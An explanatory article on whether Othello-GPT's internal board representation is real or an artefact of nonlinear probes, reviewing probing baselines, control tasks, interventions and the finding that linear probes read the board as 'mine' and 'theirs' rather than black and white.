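# Othello-GPT's board representation and the failed attempt to explain it away as a probe artefact

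## What is Othello-GPT, and what would it mean to explain its board away?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, without a picture of the board, the rules, or a record of which discs changed colour. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the network. The probes classified squares as empty, black or white with high accuracy at each point in a game, and the researchers concluded that the network represents the board.

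This matters beyond Othello because developers train language models in much the same way, on text instead of moves, and people disagree about what the training produces. Some argue that it yields only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the text. Others think it can yield a world model, which in the weak sense used here means an internal representation of the state of whatever process generates the data. In Othello that state is the board position, which is small and which anyone can compute from the moves. The approach came from work on chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess transcripts and found signs that the models tracked the board, but they did not examine the form of any internal representation.

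However, a probe is itself a trained program, so the board might have come from the probe rather than the network. This is the probe-artefact hypothesis. In its strongest form it turned out to be false, though it was reasonable to suspect.

### The game

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, with columns A to H from left to right and rows 1 to 8 from the top. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E5 and black on D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each move must outflank at least one opposing disc, meaning that the new disc and another of the same colour stand at the two ends of an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs. Every outflanked disc then flips to the mover's colour. A player who can't outflank anything forfeits the turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

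The sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* opens with Black playing on C4. The white disc on D4 is now between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White replies on C3. The disc on D4 is now diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5, so it turns white again.

A transcript of those two moves reads "C4, C3". The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, but D4 is not in the transcript. D4 never appears in the transcript of any game, because discs already fill the four centre squares when play begins.

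The occupied squares are easy to work out from a transcript, because any square outside the centre holds a disc once it has been played. Colour is harder, because the effect of a move depends on the rest of the board. A white disc played on C3 turns D4 only if D4 is black and the run of black discs starting there ends in a white one. A linear function of the moves can't express that condition, because it gives each move a fixed weight for or against "D4 is white" and adds up the weights, regardless of how the moves affect one another. This is why Li and colleagues call the board state a nonlinear function of the moves.

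Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later reanalysed the network, adds two difficulties in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A single move can flip discs far away from it. And while a programmer would update the board move by move, a network of this design has only a fixed number of processing steps in which to compute the board for every point in the game in parallel. So if Othello-GPT does represent the board, producing that representation takes a good deal of computation.

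### The model

Othello-GPT is a transformer, like the GPT language models but much smaller. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and a game is a sequence of these words. The network turns each word into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through eight layers. In each layer, eight components called attention heads carry information only from earlier moves to later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the vector for the latest move into a score for each of the 60 possible next moves.

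All the network's weights started out random, including the 512 numbers for each word. Nothing marked C3 and C4 as neighbours, or indicated that the words referred to places on a grid. In training, the network received a partial game and produced its scores, and an algorithm then adjusted the weights to make the actual next move more probable, regardless of whether that move helped the player win.

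Li and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on two sets of games:

- The championship set combines 7,605 and 132,921 games from two online archives of human play, about 140,000 in all. The researchers held back a fifth of them for validation.
- The synthetic set contains 20 million games of random legal moves, with about 3.8 million more for validation.

The random games make for the cleaner experiment because strategy doesn't help predict the next move. A predictor can do little better than spread its probability over the legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the board. Most follow-up work uses the model trained on these games, and "Othello-GPT" without further qualification means that model.

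To test the training, the researchers checked whether the model's highest-scoring move was legal at each step of the validation games. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship version 5.17%, and an untrained copy 93.29%. The two training sets differ in both size and kind, so the gap between the trained versions has no single obvious cause. The measure is also lenient, because it checks only the top-ranked move and ignores the rest of the ranking.

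Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised games. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise them all, but a validation game might still share a long opening with a training game. They therefore built a new training set that left out every game starting with one of Black's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. They retrained the network from scratch on 20 million games from the remaining three quarters. On move sequences absent from its training, its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Recall of whole sequences can't explain this result, because a game from the missing quarter differs from every training game at the first move.

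This result is narrower than it may sound. The researchers acknowledge that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test boards may well have come up in training. They answer that the network only ever receives moves, never a board, which seems right as far as memorised input goes. The four openings are also reflections or rotations of one another, so the missing quarter contains no type of position that the other three lack. This makes the test easier by an unknown amount, since a network with no built-in grid can't simply rotate or reflect the board. The test rules out the replay of stored games, but the network might still have applied a large stock of local rules of thumb learned from the other three quarters. To find out whether it used anything like a board, the researchers had to look at its internal workings.

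### Activations, probes and interventions

Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Othello-GPT produces a vector of 512 activations for every move at every layer. Thirty moves into a game, that comes to 240 vectors, or more than 120,000 unlabelled numbers.

A probe is a separate classifier that takes such a vector and predicts some property from it. Here the property is whether a square is empty, black or white. A simple program can supply the correct answers by replaying the moves. Li and colleagues paired activations with true square states, trained the probes on 80% of the pairs and measured their errors on the rest. This training changes the probe's weights but not Othello-GPT's.

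Probes differ in how much computing they can do themselves. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one for each possible state of the square, and picks the state with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra middle layer, so it can combine features as well as read them. In the 2022 experiments, the nonlinear probes did well and the linear ones did poorly. That difference is much of the reason to suspect that the probes were computing the board themselves.

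An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the board, but not whether the network had already worked out the board or the probe did the last and hardest part. To investigate further, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations partway through the network's computation and observing how the output changes. Suppose the disc on E6 is white. The researcher adjusts the activations until the probe reads E6 as black, lets the network finish, and compares its predictions with the moves that would be legal if E6 were black. If the predictions fit the altered board, the numbers that the probe reads affect the network's predictions.

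Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, tells the same story as a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow sits outside a window, out of sight of an Othello board, while two players call out their moves. After many games it starts to call out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. Then someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. A prankster rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing, and rearranging them to an intervention.

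The parable makes probing look a bit more direct than it is. Anyone can see seeds on a windowsill, but finding a board in 512 numbers requires first training a probe on the right answers. That training raises the worry that the board is an artefact of the probe.

### Reduction and dissolution

If someone fully explained, down to the weights and activations, why a probe on Othello-GPT outputs a board, we might keep the board in our account of the network or remove it, depending on the explanation.

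We keep the board if the explanation is a reduction, which explains a property by the lower-level facts it consists in. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that this never led anyone to say that light doesn't exist. A reduction of Othello-GPT's board would specify which activation patterns stand for which states of which squares, and how the later layers use those patterns. The patterns would be only numbers, but as with light, that alone would be no reason to doubt that the board exists.

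We strike it out if the explanation is a dissolution. *Righting a Wrong Question* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a mirage to illustrate the difference between explaining a belief and explaining it away. A traveller in the desert sees a lake, but no lake is among the causes of that experience. Hot air near the ground bends light from the sky towards the traveller's eyes, so a patch of sky looks like water.

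An account of this sort is an error theory. It denies that the apparent property is there and explains why it seemed to be. The term is most familiar from ethics, where error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth but that the world doesn't contain the properties, such as wrongness, that would make them true (Joyce, *Error theory*). Yudkowsky's *Dissolving the Question* (2008) argues that proving a belief false leaves the belief unexplained, and that a question is dissolved only when one can show, step by step, how the mistaken impression arises.

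The same backward tracing works for Othello-GPT. When a probe classifies D4 as white, we can trace the causes of that output back into the network. If they include a pattern that stands for the state of D4, the network does represent that square, and the remaining task is reduction. If the network supplies little more than a record of the moves, and the probe itself works out the colours, the output resembles the mirage. There is also an awkward case in between, in which the network computes the board but doesn't use it.

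According to the probe-artefact hypothesis, the probe creates the appearance of a board in the network. This has the general form of an error theory because it offers a way the board could appear to be there without being there. Experiments are needed to determine whether the probe did create that appearance.

### The order of events

The first interventions appeared alongside the first probes, so the causal evidence did not begin as a reply to doubts about the probes.

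- October 2022: Li and colleagues release their paper, which contains both the probes and the first interventions. Their probes label squares as black, white or empty, and they conclude that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.
- March 2023: Nanda reports that a linear probe succeeds after all if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The same post describes the first linear interventions, tried on a handful of positions.
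- September 2023: Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeat this work systematically, with 1,000 test cases for the interventions. Wattenberg was also an author of the 2022 paper.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

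## Why might the board have come from the probe instead of the model?

Li and colleagues trained both their linear and their nonlinear probes with colour coding, and only the nonlinear ones recovered the board well.

The linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the vector of activations, W holds the learned weights, and softmax turns the three weighted sums into probabilities. The nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). Its middle layer computes weighted sums, called hidden units, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. Without ReLU, the two rounds of summing would be equivalent to one, and the probe would be linear.

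The table shows the percentage of squares the probes got wrong on held-out positions. The random network is an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

| Layer | Linear, random network | Linear, Othello-GPT | Nonlinear, random network | Nonlinear, Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
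| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Linear probes get 20.4 to 23.1% of squares wrong on Othello-GPT, only a few percentage points better than on the random network. The nonlinear probes' error falls to 1.7% at layer 7, compared with about 26% on the random network. When the researchers repeated the probing 100 times with different random seeds, the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 percentage points, so these differences aren't noise. The version of the model trained on championship games showed the same pattern more weakly, with a best nonlinear error of 9.4%.

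A probe that always answered "empty" would be right 52.95% of the time by Li and colleagues' figures, but their wording is confusing and the true figure is probably nearer 47%. After t moves, 60 − t squares are still empty, an average of about 30 of the 64 over a full game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured 46% on random games. Every probe in the table, including those on the random network, easily beats even 52.95%.

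The two Othello-GPT columns use the same network and differ only in the probe. At layer 7, adding one layer to the probe cuts the error from 22.2% to 1.7%, so perhaps that extra layer was computing the board.

### How a probe could work out the board

Because the moves of an Othello game determine the board, a probe could in principle compute the board from activations that preserve only the moves. It would have to recover which squares the players used and in what order, then apply the flips. Nanda describes an extreme case where a researcher uses a much more powerful model as the "probe", and it extracts the moves and computes the board from scratch. Its accuracy would be excellent, but that would not be evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board.

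Information theory makes this more precise. Let M be the moves, B the board and A the activations. The information that the activations carry about the board is

I(B; A) = H(B) − H(B | A),

where H(B) is the uncertainty about the board before anyone looks at the activations, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The network computes A from M, so A can't carry more information about the board than M does. But it can easily carry as much. If no two games produce exactly the same activations, then A identifies the game, the game fixes the board, and H(B | A) is zero. This can be just as true of a network with random weights. In that sense an untrained network may contain complete information about the board, and an ideal probe would score 100% on it.

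Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They showed that, under a mild assumption, a network's internal vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that a probe learning a task is no different from a probe finding the relevant structure in the network, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can get.

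On this view, the board's presence in Othello-GPT is trivial, because any network that preserved the moves would have it. The interesting question is how much of the work of computing the board the network has already done, as measured by how easily a limited probe can extract it. The same paper concedes that "ease of extraction" needs a proper definition.

A limited probe can also do fairly well without replaying the game. Garg measured how accurately a square's state can be predicted from simple summaries of the moves, without working out any flips. Knowing only the square's position and the number of moves so far gives 62% accuracy under colour coding. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, and who played it, raises this to 66%. Adding whether the square has ever been played, by whom and how long ago raises it to 80%. This last summary describes the board as it would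 be if discs never changed colour.

A classifier can label about 80% of squares correctly without computing any flips, which is roughly the accuracy the linear probes reached in 2022. Garg's linear colour probe, which had less training data, reached only 74.5%. When Garg gave a linear probe both the activations and a summary that leaves out flips, it did no better than with the summary alone. The linear colour probes therefore provide no evidence that the network tracks flips.

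Garg's nonlinear probe, by contrast, reached 89%, which closes 45% of the gap between the no-flip board and a perfect score. The 98.3% from the 2022 nonlinear probe would close more than 90% of it, although the two experiments used different test positions. Scores that high require either the network or the probe to have computed most of the flips, and the probe results alone don't show which.

### The earlier argument about probes

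Language researchers had been arguing about this for three years before anyone probed Othello-GPT. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a network encodes grammar, or only that the probe has learned grammar. They pointed out that if a network's activations preserve its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from those activations.

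Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to compare the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. In the real task, the probe labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so the probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

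They tested probes on the language model ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden ReLU layer, the design later used on Othello-GPT, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on grammar but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Shrinking the layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

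Choosing the simplest probe available has its own problems. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, found that with very simple probes, a representation that encodes only each word's identity almost always appears to encode more grammar than BERT, a model that takes the whole sentence into account. They called this nonsensical and proposed plotting accuracy against complexity for a whole range of probes. In an appendix, Li and colleagues similarly varied the number of hidden units in their probe and found that accuracy rose with it. That result fits both a probe that computes the board itself and one that needs a few hidden units to decode it.

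Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the debate and separated several problems that people had often conflated. A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and probes can extract a surprising amount even from the features of random networks. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to extend them to anything larger. Even high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues cite this review as their reason for doing interventions as well as probing.

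Later work refined control tasks without replacing them:

- *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomising the labels and randomising the representations amount to the same control.
- *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether control accuracy belongs to the probe alone, since the representations may themselves carry information that helps with the random labels.
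- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probes.

Control tasks don't fit Othello very well, though. They measure whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, whereas the worry about Othello-GPT is that the probe can calculate flips. A probe that is bad at memorising labels might still be good at calculating flips. *Refit the Probe* (2026) comes closest to applying control tasks to this problem. It examines networks that keep track of a changing state, for example while processing nested brackets. Control probes, trained on labels shuffled between sequences, stayed at the baseline of about 24% on the bracket task, while the real probes reached 100%. This rules out memorisation, but a probe that calculated the state from stored inputs would give the same result, because shuffling the labels would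 defeat the calculation too.

A more relevant test compares the probe with what can be predicted from the input alone, and sometimes it shows that the suspicion was justified. Garg also re-examined probes that seemed to show that the chatbot Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, without a language model, did about as well, and both scored 98% for age. The chatbot may still represent these traits, but the probes' accuracy can't establish that it does.

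### Three explanations of the nonlinear probes

"The probe did it" can mean different things, with different consequences for the board. At least three explanations are worth separating:

- The computing probe: the network preserves information about the moves, and the probe works out the board from it. This is the probe-artefact hypothesis in its strongest form.
- The idle board: the network does work out the board, but predicts moves by some other route.
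- The translating probe: the network represents the board in a different and simpler code, and the nonlinear probe converts that code into colours.

We would have to remove the board from our account of the network only if the probe computes the board itself. If the network encodes the board but doesn't use it, the network still represents the board in the weak sense, but the board no longer explains how the network predicts legal moves. If the probe translates the network's own encoding of the board into the researchers' labels, the board is real and the labels are just awkward. The three explanations also make different predictions.

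| Explanation | Weaker probes | Random network | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing probe | Fail whatever the labels, because they can't work out flips | The nonlinear probe does about as well as on Othello-GPT, if it can get at the moves | The probe's output changes, but the model's predictions don't come to fit the altered board |
| Idle board | Succeed or fail depending on the code | The nonlinear probe fails | The probe's output changes and the predictions stay much as they were |
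| Translating probe | Succeed once the labels match the network's code | The nonlinear probe fails | The predictions come to fit the altered board, and simpler edits should work too |

Even if the network stores only the moves and the probe computes the board from them, an intervention could still make the network's predictions fit the altered board. Changing the activations might happen to turn the stored moves into those of another game that leads to that board. This can't happen with a board that no legal game reaches, so such boards make the better test.

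The 2022 results couldn't show whether the probe was computing the board itself or translating the model's own representation into colours. In either case, linear probes would fail on colours and nonlinear ones would succeed. Li and colleagues concluded that there was another explanation, that the network's representation of the board is itself nonlinear, in which case the probe needs its hidden layer just to read it.

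Probes can find properties that a network has no use for, so a probe could recover a board that the network computes but ignores. Belinkov describes an experiment in which some property had the same value in every training example and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies a model of another board game and reports only a weak causal link between the board that a probe recovers and the model's next move. Training the model jointly with a board probe barely improved the legality of its moves, and the probe's board was more accurate than the model's own predictions.

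Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks on variants of Othello in which discs never flip. Their probes recovered the board almost perfectly, but edits made through those probes didn't make the networks' predictions match the altered board. This doesn't quite prove that the networks weren't using the board. In one variant, a different editing method worked when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game, so the probes may just have been the wrong tool for changing the board.

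### Who suspected the probe?

Careful readers worried that the probe might have computed Othello-GPT's board, and they tried to rule this out. No one seems to have asserted outright that it did.

Nanda states the worry most clearly, calling it crucial to check whether a probe reads out a feature or computes it from simpler ones. Nanda also suggests that the model might represent the board without using it, with the probe picking up "vestigial features" or a side effect of some more useful computation. But in the same post, Nanda judges the original interventions to be very strong evidence that the probe had found something real and that the model's computation depended on it. Nanda was still bothered that the techniques seemed too powerful, since someone who properly understood a network should be able to use simpler ones.

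According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing some computation on top of an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. If Olah was right, part of the result came from the probe, but the network still represented the board.

Yuan and Søgaard write in their introduction that a negative result in their experiments would have suggested that the earlier evidence was a "(spurious) effect of the probing paradigm". Their result was positive, and they present it as stronger support for the world model than the earlier papers gave, so quoting the phrase alone could wrongly make them look like sceptics.

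Papers still raise this worry as a standard caution, despite the evidence against it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the 2022 result by noting that the probe may have computed the board, and then describes the later linear results. Others omit the caution, such as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which calls it the "natural conclusion" from the nonlinear probes' low error rates that Othello-GPT has learned a model of the board. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from low error rates alone. Li and colleagues were more careful and wrote only that the probe "may be recovering" a nontrivial representation, before turning to interventions.

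All of this is separate from the broader claim that language models learn only surface statistics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended a version of that claim in response to a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose probes recovered the locations of real places from a language model's activations. Marcus had "little doubt" about the results, but objected that correlations with location don't add up to a causal model of the world. He also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who bet that the system wouldn't use the recovered positions to work out distances between cities. Davis's bet resembles the concern that Othello-GPT might represent the board without using it, but it is about geography.

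Someone could accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and still agree with Marcus about large language models. And even if the probe had computed the board itself, the network might have learned more than surface statistics by modelling the game in some other way.

### How much does the random network rule out?

The random network seems to directly test whether the probe computes the board itself. It has the same architecture as Othello-GPT and receives the same moves, and the researchers trained the same kind of nonlinear probe on it. If that probe could work out the board from the moves, it should have done so here too. It got about 26% of squares wrong, so it seems training must have put the board into the network.

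This is evidence against the probe computing the board itself, but it is weaker than it appears, because the test depends on the probe having access to the moves. Suppose a probe knew exactly which squares held discs but guessed each disc's colour at random. If 47% of squares are empty on average, 53% hold a disc, so the probe would get about 26% of all squares wrong. That is almost exactly the error on the random network. A probe that also knew who had placed each disc would get only around 20% wrong, without computing any flips. So the probe on the random network probably failed because it couldn't tell who had played where, which it would have needed to know before it could compute flips.

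Brodjian and colleagues' variants support this reading. Their measure, probe skill, is the share of errors that a probe removes compared with always guessing each square's most common state, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. In two of the variants, discs never flip. In the first, a disc's colour depends only on its square, and the probes scored 1.000 on a random network, which means they could detect which squares were occupied. In the second, a disc's colour depends on who placed it, and the nonlinear probe scored only 0.588 on a random network, although the same kind of probe scored 0.983 when it received the moves directly.

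That second variant had no flips, so working them out can't have been the obstacle. The random network had scrambled the moves so much that a small probe couldn't recover who had played where. The trained network scored 0.990, hardly better than a probe given the moves themselves. A trained network can therefore score much higher than a random one just because training makes the moves easier to recover.

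The moves themselves make a better baseline. If a probe of this size can compute the board, it should be able to do so when it receives the moves directly. Brodjian and colleagues ran this test on standard Othello as well, which makes it the closest thing to a direct test of the computing probe:

| What the probe receives | Linear probe skill | Nonlinear probe skill |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of a random network | 0.577 | 0.583 |
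| The moves themselves | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| Activations of the trained network | 0.975 | 0.976 |

The nonlinear probe makes about 19% as many errors as the trivial predictor when given the moves, but 2.4% as many when given the trained network's activations. With the moves as input, the hidden layer improves the score by only 0.017, so it can't be doing much to work out flips. These probes used player-relative labels instead of colours, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because Garg's no-flip summary is almost equally accurate with both (80% for colours and 81% for player-relative labels).

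The pattern across layers also suggests that the board came from the model. On Othello-GPT, the 2022 nonlinear probes' error falls from 11.3% at layer 1 to 1.7% at layer 7, while on the random network it rises slightly. If the probe were working out the board by itself, the steady improvement across the trained network's layers would be hard to explain. The direct test shows that even the complete list of moves isn't enough for a probe of this kind to work out the board. So although the network might collect the moves gradually, as attention brings in information from earlier moves at every layer, that alone wouldn't explain the low error.

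The probe might still be computing the board if the trained network arranges the moves in a form that is easier to use than the raw list. No baseline can rule out every such arrangement. But a small hidden layer would have to get nearly all the flips right from that arrangement, when the same kind of layer gets nowhere near that from the raw moves. The network would then already have done most of the computation needed to find the board state, and the probe would only be translating the result.

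## Why did linear probes fail on black and white but succeed on mine and theirs?

If the nonlinear probes were translating, the activations had to contain a simpler record of the board, which a linear probe should have been able to read given the right labels. Nanda found those labels in March 2023. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Because the turn changes after every move, the record for a disc that stays white alternates between "mine" and "theirs". A linear probe can read this record almost perfectly, but it can't convert the record into a colour, because the colour also depends on whose turn it is.

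### Two predictions

Li and colleagues had concluded that the board representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way", and Wattenberg agreed, but Olah expected an underlying linear representation. Nanda, who heard about their discussion only later, reports that Olah committed to the prediction in advance.

The disagreement mattered because much interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A weighted sum of the activations is enough to read such a feature, and neurons in later layers already compute weighted sums, so they can use any combination of these features directly. If Wattenberg was right, Othello-GPT's later layers were somehow using a nonlinear representation of the board, and many of the field's tools would be a poor fit. Nanda leaned towards Olah's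 view, but took the success of the 2022 interventions as moderate evidence for Wattenberg's.

### A neuron that switched colours

Nanda started with activation patching rather than probes. This technique runs a network on two nearly identical inputs and copies activations from one run into the other to find which ones account for the difference in output. Nanda took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed the last one, so that the square C0 went from legal to illegal. (Nanda numbers squares and layers from zero.) Nanda then copied single neurons from the original run into the altered one. Neuron 1393 in layer 5, the sixth of eight layers, alone restored 75% of the lost score for C0.

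To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Some had black on D1 and white on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game, the neuron tended to be active on every other move, but these were odd moves in some games and even moves in others.

Nanda then reversed the colours on alternate moves before averaging the boards. The average now clearly showed an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement lets the player move to C0 if it is empty. The neuron also directly raised the network's score for C0.

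The preference for "theirs" on D1 and "mine" on E2 appeared in the neuron's own activations, without the use of a probe and before Nanda had trained one on such labels. The neuron is an imperfect detector of the diagonal arrangement. Nearly all its highest activations came from positions with that arrangement, but many other positions with the same arrangement gave negative activations.

Nanda then wrote in the project notes that linear probes might be failing because the game is turn-based. The quickest test was to train one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, still using colour labels. Both probes were nearly perfect.

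For each square, Nanda subtracted each probe's weights for "white" from its weights for "black" to get a single direction in the activations. The two probes' directions were nearly opposite, so the direction that pointed towards "black" on Black's turn pointed towards "white" on White's turn. The probe for Black's turn also worked fairly well on White's turn when Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" answers, though less well in the corners.

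This first test was a little easier than the one in 2022 because Nanda left out games in which a player had to pass, as well as the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves oddly. On the first move, for example, its activation vector is about 20 times as long as on any other.

### Why no weighted sum gives the colour

Let m = +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t = +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, written as +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product mt.

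| Player to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | Colour, mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the four cases are equally common, so that m, t and mt all average zero. The covariance between colour and ownership is then

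E[mt · m] = E[m²t] = E[t] = 0,

because m² is always 1. In the same way, the covariance between colour and turn is E[mt · t] = E[m] = 0. Half of all "mine" discs are black, and half of all discs on Black's turn are black, so neither fact alone tells you anything about the colour. Together they determine it completely.

A linear probe can only compute a score such as am + bt + d and classify a square as black when the score is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding these gives d > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs −a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, and adding these gives d < 0. No choice of weights can therefore get all four cases right, which is known as the XOR problem.

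A score of this kind can get three of the four cases right, but the training method keeps a linear probe from doing better than guessing. The researchers trained their probes to minimise cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. With four equally common cases, cross-entropy is lowest when a, b and d are all zero, which amounts to a fifty-fifty guess.

This also explains why the single-turn probes succeeded. When t is constant, the colour equals m if Black is about to move and −m if White is. A linear probe trained on all positions has to use one set of weights for both cases, so the two halves of its training data cancel out.

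One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem, because the product can be written as

mt = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

If m and t have the same sign, one of the ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the result is +1. If they have opposite signs, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. For an empty square, m = 0, so one term is 1, the other is 0, and the result is 0. A nonlinear probe therefore needs only two hidden units per square to convert ownership into colour, and it doesn't have to work out any flips.

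Nanda guessed that the 2022 probes had learned something like this. He considered reverse-engineering one to check, but decided it would be too much trouble.

The new labels give the probe only one bit of extra help, because a researcher has to know whose turn it is to write them. Anyone can get that bit by counting moves, and it doesn't reveal which discs have been flipped. The new labels also don't make the task easier in general, because t² = 1 means that ownership is equally the product of colour and turn. If Othello-GPT had stored colours as directions, linear probes would have succeeded on black and white and failed on mine and theirs.

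### How many errors should the colour probes have made?

The algebra gives a rough prediction for the linear colour probes. Suppose such a probe identifies every empty square correctly but performs at chance on the colour of each disc.

The part about empty squares is realistic because, as Li and colleagues point out, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested a linear probe on the simpler question of whether a square is empty. It was right 76.8% of the time on the network's initial vectors, and 98.9% of the time just after the first layer's attention heads had added information from the earlier moves.

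By the 2022 figures, about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that found every disc but guessed its colour would therefore have an error rate of 0.47 × 0.5, or about 23.5%. If 53% of squares hold a disc, which is probably closer to the truth, that rate would be 26.5%. The linear colour probes of 2022 had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1%, and later ones about 25%, which is roughly what you would expect from probes that find the discs but do little better than chance on their colours.

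Real probes can do slightly better than this estimate because the four cases aren't quite equally common. A player adds one disc with each move and flips at least one more, so they tend to own a little over half the discs afterwards. If the share were 55%, a probe that always predicted the colour of the last player to move would get 45% of discs wrong, and the error over all squares would fall from 26.5% to about 24%. A linear probe may also use some information about who first played on a square. Garg's linear baseline, which uses each square's own history but ignores flips, gets 24% of squares wrong with colour labels.

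### The systematic test

Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues replaced the separate probes for odd and even moves with one linear probe per layer, trained on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". They used the network that Li and colleagues had released. They had 3.5 million games for training, though about 100,000 samples were enough, and tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got right, with the layers labelled as in the paper.

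| Layer as listed | Linear, colours | Nonlinear, colours | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

On a 64-square board, 75% accuracy means 16 wrong squares. At 99.6%, the probe makes about one mistake in every four boards.

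The linear probe trained on mine and theirs is more accurate than the nonlinear probe trained on black and white, 99.6% to 98.7%. This makes sense if the nonlinear probe also has to multiply by the turn, but would be very odd if its success came from its greater computing power. Garg later trained both kinds of probe on mine and theirs and got 98.6% with the linear one and 98.5% with the nonlinear one, so the hidden layer did not improve accuracy with these labels.

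Adding the activations to Garg's summary of the moves without flips raised a linear probe's accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9% with player-relative labels, though it had not helped with colour labels.

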